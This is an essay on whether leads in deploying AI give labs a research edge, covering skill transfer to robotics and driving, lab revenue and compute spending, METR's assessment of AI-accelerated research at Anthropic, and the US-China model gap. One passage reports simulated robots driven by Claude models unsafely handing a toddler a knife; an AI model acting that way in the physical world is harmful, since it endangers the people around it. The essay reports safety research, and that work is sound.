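It is much easier to find general skill carrying over to a specialist field than the reverse. In 2023 Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google had trained further on medical questions, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Later that year Microsoft researchers reached 90.2 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, without any extra training. They showed it worked examples resembling each question, had it answer several times with the options shuffled, and took the most common answer. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from treating patients, but a model trained on medicine ought to have an advantage on this sort of test.

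In 2024, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that shares a parent with Google, built a research model called EMMA from Google's general model, Gemini. Waymo trained EMMA to take in camera images and describe in text the path the car should follow. EMMA did well on public driving tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power for a model that has to run in a car. Gemini gave Waymo a good starting point, though the driving still depended on driving data.

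Robot makers use a similar method. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers in 2023 took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result was a *vision-language-action model*, which takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs movements.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, is a recent model of this type. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. One model kept track of the overall task and another moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts or the speed, so it's hard to know how close this is to ordinary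 factory work.

Until recently, general models without such training were of little use for controlling robots. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues had language models steer a simulated arm directly. The best finished 5.5 percent of the kitchen tasks, and many finished none. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model. According to Williams, it briefly topped the RoboDojo robot-control ranking, ahead of models that companies had built specifically for robots.

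Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in November. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and afterwards kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

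| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

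This is very good performance for models that nobody designed to control robots, and it's hard to explain unless abilities such as planning, spatial reasoning and programming carry over. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reported a compatible result with simulated arms, where general agents needed no demonstrations for tasks that were mostly planning. It is unclear how much robot data, if any, went into training Astra, so some of its skill may come from specialised practice.

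### What text may leave out

Someone who thinks a deployment lead matters could object that experiments on mathematics and code miss the most valuable data. The internet has plenty of descriptions of pouring water, but it doesn't record the forces in a person's wrist. A company that operates cars or robots every day collects data that no rival can download. If general capability includes understanding the physical world, the frontier laboratories might need that data.

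The first half of this objection has good support. RoboColiseum, another simulated contest, pitted four leading general models against specialist robot controllers. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were far ahead on following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialist on tasks with complicated movements, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently make the movement but lacked something that people learn by picking up pots.

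Good behaviour may not carry over well either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations both as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the real rate would be different. Still, a developer can't assume that safety training in text will hold in a robot.

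Speed is a separate problem that more physical data wouldn't necessarily fix. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands. Williams adds that a model as large as Astra can't run on board a robot, so a robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Specialist models may therefore still be used in cars and robots even if general models understand the task better.

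There is much less evidence for the second half of the objection, that physical data would make a model more capable at unrelated work. Robot demonstrations have made models better at controlling robots. Driving skill might help in warehouses, since both settings require a model to judge distances and predict how things move, but that would still be an application-domain lead spreading to a neighbouring field. Google is the obvious company to test the claim, since it has Gemini, a robotics team and a sister company with extensive driving records. A convincing test would be to train one version of Gemini with the driving data and one without, then compare them on chemistry or law. No public result of that kind seems to exist.

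### Composer's borrowed base

Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in 2026, on Kimi K2.5, a general model that Moonshot gives away. This suggests that leading in one field is not a good route to general capability, because otherwise Cursor's strong position in coding should have left it well placed to build a good general model itself.

Cursor then specialised the model with more pretraining on a large collection of code, followed by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor's own tools, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that this round used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working program and Composer had to rebuild it until the original tests passed. These tasks need real software but no customers, and they were a major part of the training, alongside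 Cursor's separate training on user behaviour.

The resulting model, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their strongest settings. Its fast version cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Claude at its strongest setting. A company can evidently come close to the frontier in one field by training somebody else's general model heavily on that field's problems. The published scores are all for coding, so they can't show whether Composer became better or worse than Kimi at anything else.

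The example is limited evidence about transfer. Cursor is small compared with Google or OpenAI, and starting from a free model is sensible for anyone who wants a product quickly, whatever they could learn from their users. Cursor's next step is more informative. It turned to SpaceXAI, its partner on Grok 4.5, to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. SpaceXAI had a data centre with as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips.

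## Company records on revenue, compute and AI-assisted research

Cursor got the chips for its larger model from a partner. Most developers have to pay for theirs, and some of the money comes from customers. If the chips lead to a better model, that model attracts more customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

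For deployment revenue to support a research lead, customers have to pay for a large share of the compute, and serving them must not use most of it. Company accounts from late 2026 give some figures on both.

### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still privately owned, so its figures come from leaks and what it tells investors. Its revenue was about $10 billion in the same quarter, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, and it had more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

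Investors have to cover any costs that exceed revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter as $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. For 2025, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) summarises a leaked OpenAI statement, and Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's costs from press reports late in the year.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) | Share of costs that revenue covered |
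|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 46% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 97% |

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its costs, and OpenAI's covers about half. The comparison is rough. Anthropic counts the full value of sales by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Counting a partner's share as both revenue and cost moves the percentage closer to 100. OpenAI's quarterly loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs, which raises its percentage. About $2 billion of Anthropic's costs were non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

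Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, for research and customers together, and its revenue was 1.72 times that, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On those figures, Anthropic reached the top of the rankings using only about $10 billion of investors' money.

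Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to honour these contracts while its customers can leave at any time.

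Lenders are financing much of this construction. According to Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's data centres, institutional investors lend money up front against the company's promise of long-term payments, and suppliers such as Google and the chipmaker Broadcom bear part of the risk. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near future. Anthropic also raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock-market debut ever, the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

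Customer revenue therefore pays for the chips Anthropic uses today, and lenders and shareholders expect future revenue to pay for later ones. Current revenue helps Anthropic raise that money, because few lenders would accept an $895 billion promise from a company without customers. OpenAI is also relying on future revenue, though its current revenue is weaker. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its own listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

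More compute has not reliably meant a better model. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, and puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. Anthropic is catching up quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. But Anthropic ranked first in October and November 2026 after several years with fewer chips than its main rival.

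### Chips for users or for research

A chip can't answer a customer's question and run an experiment at the same time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve its users, leaving 40 for research. A rival with 50 units that uses 10 for its users also has 40 left. The two can do the same amount of research, although the first has twice as much compute in total.

That describes a single moment, when the number of chips is fixed, but over a year or two revenue from users also pays for more chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 at 40 percent, so each dollar of revenue cost 60 cents of compute to earn. At that margin, the first laboratory's 60 units of service earn enough to pay for 100 units, which is all the compute it has. The rival's 10 units earn enough for about 17, so investors have to pay for the other 33. Including salaries would make both laboratories'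 finances look worse, but the first could keep up its research for much longer if investors stopped funding them.

Epoch AI has worked out the actual split for three companies, using figures that the companies released or the press reported. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ million) | Research compute ($ million) | Compute for serving users ($ million) | Research share of compute |
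|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

Z.ai spent nearly seven dollars on research compute for every dollar of revenue. In February 2026 it released GLM-5, then the top-ranked open model, so in this case investors funded the research that a large customer base is supposed to fund. It is less clear whether Z.ai can sustain this spending, because its costs were more than eleven times its revenue.

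Anthropic shows that a company can grow very fast and still spend heavily on research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and that most of it went to research and development. Epoch AI's figures imply that customers accounted for 40 percent in 2025, so their share appears to have fallen even as revenue multiplied. The two estimates rest on different documents, so the fall may partly reflect differences in accounting.

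Some Chinese developers describe the opposite experience. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI was putting a great deal of compute into next-generation research. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July after K3 made its app more popular, which fits Lin's description.

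The difference is probably in how easily each company can use its revenue to get more compute. Anthropic met a surge of demand by renting extra compute at short notice. This was expensive, and Anthropic gives it as the main reason for its return to an operating loss. It could even rent from a competitor, since SpaceX leases data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A Chinese company has fewer sources of compute, partly because of American export controls on chips. If it can't use its revenue to get more chips, every new user takes compute away from research, and a deployment lead could set back its frontier research.

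All these figures are estimates or accounting categories, and neither kind shows exactly what the chips were doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job by type and have auditors check the log. In their example, a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on making models more capable agrees to slow down, cutting that share to 20 percent and spending 51 percent on serving customers. Under such a plan, a laboratory would naturally use the chips it takes off research for deployment.

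### Large audiences and strong models

If users led to better models by bringing in money, the companies with the most users should tend to have the best models. OpenAI fits this pattern fairly well. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users, and OpenAI's models have been at or near the top throughout. Google also has a very popular chatbot, and its models compete for first place.

Meta does not fit this pattern, because its assistant had a billion users long before its models caught up, and its money came from advertising. In China, ByteDance's Doubao had at least 382 million monthly users in July 2026, about nine times as many as Moonshot's Kimi. Yet in October, Moonshot had the strongest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index.

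User counts are least informative for Anthropic. OpenAI earned about $10 in the third quarter for each of its billion weekly users, while Anthropic's $17 billion comes to about $70 for each of the 245 million monthly users it was estimated to have in May. The gap is wide, although Anthropic's user base has probably grown since May, which would lower the figure, and much of its revenue comes from businesses that never open the Claude app. Landymore attributes Anthropic's position to the corporate customers it won with coding tools, while OpenAI concentrated more on consumers. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, but in August it expected them to bring in only about $1 billion a year.

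The kind of deployment lead that funds research is a lead among customers who use AI heavily and pay for it. By that measure Anthropic has a deployment lead too, which makes its success much less puzzling. But it is then hard to tell whether the deployment lead produced the strong models or the reverse, because companies buy Claude largely for its ability to write software. With Kimi, the strong model clearly came first and the users followed.

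Even a strong pattern among five companies would prove little. If their rankings by users and by model quality were unrelated, the two would still match exactly, or differ only by a swap of two neighbours, in 5 of the 120 possible arrangements, or about 4 percent of the time. Any weaker match could easily be luck. The actual rankings of OpenAI, Google, Meta, ByteDance and Anthropic are far from matching, since the company with the fewest users has the top model. That is enough to reject the idea that the company with the most users always produces the best model, but it doesn't rule out a modest tendency, which a sample of five would often fail to reveal.

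### Laboratories that use their own models

Using a model can contribute most directly to research when the users are the laboratory's own staff, because the model then helps them build the next one. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop" in this way, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

This loop needs no outside customers, and releasing the model might even reduce a laboratory's advantage, because rival laboratories can then buy access and use it in their own research.

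The companies report heavy internal use of AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, said that AI generates half of the new code at Google. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its Codex team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs in the model's training and to manage its deployment. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day to its shared codebase as they had between 2021 and 2024.

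Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output, since the two don't necessarily grow in proportion. He assumed that each line was as good as before and no wordier, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

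If coding took half of a researcher's week and every project needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. So if the eightfold figure is right, either the other work limited researchers less than this assumes, or much of the extra code is longer or less valuable than the old code. One reader of Kwa's note argued for something like the second explanation, saying that in their experience easier coding lets people test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

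Asking staff how much faster they have become is easier but less reliable. Anthropic's employees reported becoming about four times as productive with its Mythos model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR's (2026) review criticised the sample size and framing of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the results were little evidence about overall risk.

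In METR's own survey, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times and their speed 3 times. METR (2026) treats even the smaller figures with caution, with good reason. In a trial METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

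### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented the results in November, though with large parts missing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

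The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

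METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Anthropic had similarly credited human researchers for the jump in ability that came with Mythos, and ruled out significant help from the AI models of the time. If both are right, AI's contribution is very recent, and extrapolating from it is risky.

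Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it makes sense only if the methods gave Anthropic an advantage that rivals could copy. METR says, though, that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

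Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Whether the speedup exceeds two matters because Anthropic uses that threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

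Even if the pace of progress steadily doubled, the effect on a race would depend on how fast rivals were moving. A laboratory that makes two years of progress in one year pulls a year ahead of a rival still moving at the old pace. If the rival is moving at 1.7 times the old pace, it falls less than four months behind. Since the leading developers all use strong models to write code, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

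### Whether code or compute sets the pace

AI research consists largely of having ideas, writing code to test them and running the tests on many chips. AI models have made writing the code much faster, but if the tests are slow or the chips are all busy, faster coding will mostly leave more experiments waiting to run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A shortage of chips would therefore limit day-to-day research as well as the size of models.

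Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to argue against METR's 80 percent. His starting point is a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. If the laboratory also quadruples its research compute, progress is four times as fast. Tadepalli thinks a sensible laboratory would add the compute, because chips for testing ideas become more valuable when ideas are easier to code. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain. Applied to METR's figure, this split attributes 44 percent of the speed-up to AI (55 percent of 80), 36 percent to extra compute and 20 percent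 to neither.

People at Anthropic have described their work in ways that support Tadepalli's view. He quotes a researcher there who said that ideas and compute, and no longer code, were holding them up. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the coming year, but Tadepalli takes that to mean that Anthropic can keep buying more, which is consistent with compute being important.

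His division assumes, as he acknowledges, that extra chips cost about the same as earlier ones. If the price rises steeply because the laboratory has to rent at short notice or take chips away from its customers, the laboratory will add fewer chips and more of the credit belongs to AI. Anthropic paid a high price for some $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.

Anthropic's compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so the old pace of progress already had fast-growing compute behind it. Only growth above that trend could help explain why progress is now faster. Research compute may have risen modestly above the trend, if the share of compute used to serve customers really did fall from 40 percent to less than a third. Tadepalli is probably right that 80 percent is too high, but his figure of 44 percent may be too low.

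How much customers matter to this loop depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI labour and how much from compute. If nearly all of it came from AI labour, a laboratory with a strong model and hardly any customers could speed up as much as Anthropic has. The more compute contributes, the more money a laboratory needs. Anthropic's customers have been paying for all its chips, but the company also had $131 billion in the bank, enough to pay for compute at its third-quarter rate for about three years without selling anything. Investors have already paid for Z.ai's research, on a much smaller scale.

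## Comparisons between countries

Company accounts can't show whether wider use of AI helps a country's frontier research. The United States and China are the obvious countries to compare because they produce nearly all the strongest models. They differ in how people use AI, what their governments want from it, and how many chips their laboratories can get. But with only two cases, any result has several possible explanations, and people disagree even about the basic facts.

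### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Almost everyone agrees that the best models are American, but the size of the gap is disputed. Epoch AI found that every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May. It used a method that examiners developed to compare students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

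*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On its scale, each extra 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

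According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs as well as American models that were only two months old. The results on individual tests show how both could be true.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
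| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |

The first three tests are public, and the last two use tasks that developers could not study in advance. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests. Those tests may also be too easy to separate strong models, since two models can both score 96 percent even if one is much more capable. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the pattern, because V4 Pro also did far worse than GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges that CAISI took from a public platform.

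The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and Epoch AI, which is not a government body, reached a similar figure using a different method.

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores higher on the index than OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier.

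A gap in months is sensitive to small differences in score. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above GPT-5, then eight and a half months old, and just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The margin of error on each score is several points, so Kimi K2.6 could reasonably be described as matching either model. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the closed frontier by four months on average in early 2026, and by 8 index points. But Epoch AI's trend data show the frontier rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The estimates can therefore be off by a few months in either direction.

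Percentage gaps in scores are a worse way to compare the best American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026, using scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates the scores so that the leader's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where *D* is the difference in points. Fortune reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a 300-point lead, the leader wins about 85 percent of votes. The 2.7 percent gap in March 2026, when the top score was around 1,500, was about 40 points, so the leader would win about 56 percent of votes.

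The gap has narrowed, but the 2.7 percent figure is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every model's Arena score would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing any predicted win rates. The scores also depend on voters, who often can't tell whether a hard answer is right.

Other percentages have similar problems. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put China's gap with the US at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In early October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a new record low of around 3 percent. Less than three weeks later, the harder exams on the Artificial Analysis index quadrupled the leader's margin over the best open-weight model, which was Chinese. The models had not changed, so much of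 the apparent catching up had come from tests on which the top models were nearing the maximum score.

### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

The smallest credible estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models dates from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, level with GPT-5.5, which was then nearly three months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next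 for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). K3 had also done much worse than the leading American models in government tests of hacking ability. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts then put the American lead at around six months.

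Some of this back and forth is only a matter of timing. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model that matches a three-month-old American one, then takes six months to release its next major model. The developer is three months behind on release day and nine months behind just before the next release, an average of six. Journalists writing on release day and five months later will report different gaps, even though neither side's rate of progress has changed. Other Chinese developers release models in between, so the national gap fluctuates less than one company's.

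In December 2026 the gap is probably about six months or a little more. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was well behind the leader on the harder exams in October, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November. The gap between laboratories may be longer still, since all of these measures use release dates and a laboratory can hold back a model, as Anthropic did when it at first kept Mythos from the general public.

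### Who uses AI more

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects three surveys that don't support the common claim that China leads in deployment, which is often paired with the claim that America leads in research.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
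| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first survey found China well ahead, but American organisations slightly ahead in fully putting AI into their work. McKinsey's respondents in Greater China were more likely than those in North America to use AI regularly only for work (25 percent against 15), but less likely to use it both at work and at home (31 percent against 42). Company surveys also have the weakness Ding complained of, that "using AI" can mean almost anything.

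Microsoft's percentages work out to about 58 million users in the United States and 150 million in China. The Chinese figure looks too low. Microsoft extrapolates from data on its own products, which probably capture little of what people do in Chinese phone apps. China's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times as many. Even the lower estimate for ByteDance's Doubao in July 2026, 382 million monthly users, is far above Microsoft's figure for the whole country eight months earlier. By CNNIC's count, a larger share of people use generative AI in China than Microsoft estimates for the United States, but the methods differ, so the two shares should not be compared closely.

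China's lead is clearest in factories. According to CSIS, it had about 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. China also has about four times as many people, so it has only about 25% more robots per resident. Many of these robots repeat a fixed movement and contain no AI in the sense used here. China may be able to install AI in them later, which would give it an advantage in robotics.

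The other area of Chinese strength is open-weight models. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society reports that by spring 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. He also reports that in April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies, were Chinese. By June, the food-delivery company Meituan had a model in OpenRouter's top three, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

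These numbers have two problems. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while big customers of OpenAI and Anthropic usually buy directly. Also, many users of Chinese models aren't in China. Airbnb runs customer service partly on Qwen, which would appear as American AI adoption in a survey and as Chinese success in a download chart.

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was dozens of times that of MiniMax. Chinese models often cost about a tenth as much as American ones, which explains some of the difference but far from all of it. China leads in the number of people using AI, in factory robots and in downloads, while the United States leads in spending and probably in how much work companies hand over to AI, so a general Chinese lead in deployment is unproven.

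### The AI Plus plan

China's government wants a lead in AI deployment. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called AI Plus, which directs ministries and provinces to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, more than 90 percent by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

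The plan doesn't define adoption, and this makes the targets easy to hit. A phone that comes with an assistant already installed could count, whether or not its owner ever opens it. The nearest thing to a measured result is CNNIC's count of users:

- 249 million in December 2024
- 515 million in June 2025
- 602 million in December 2025, or about 43 percent of the population

The big jump in adoption came before the plan, after the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when a strong and free Chinese model suddenly became famous. Growth slowed in the six months that included the plan's launch. It would have slowed at some point anyway, and a plan aimed at hospitals and factories may not show up in a count of chatbot users. Still, the figures are consistent with better models bringing users, and there is no sign in them so far that the plan has sped up adoption.

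### General AI or applications

AI Plus has fed a debate about Beijing's aims. Graylin thinks that the United States is racing to build artificial general intelligence while China spreads "good enough" AI through its economy, and that China's strategy will be more successful. Many American commentators, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, agree that the two countries have these different aims.

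The best evidence for this view is Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training models. After the United States allowed its sale to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin reports that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggest none had been sold by spring 2026. A government that believed it was racing to build general AI would probably not slow its own laboratories this way. It might do so if it cared more about building its own chip industry, or if its laboratories could get similar chips elsewhere, as China's could until November.

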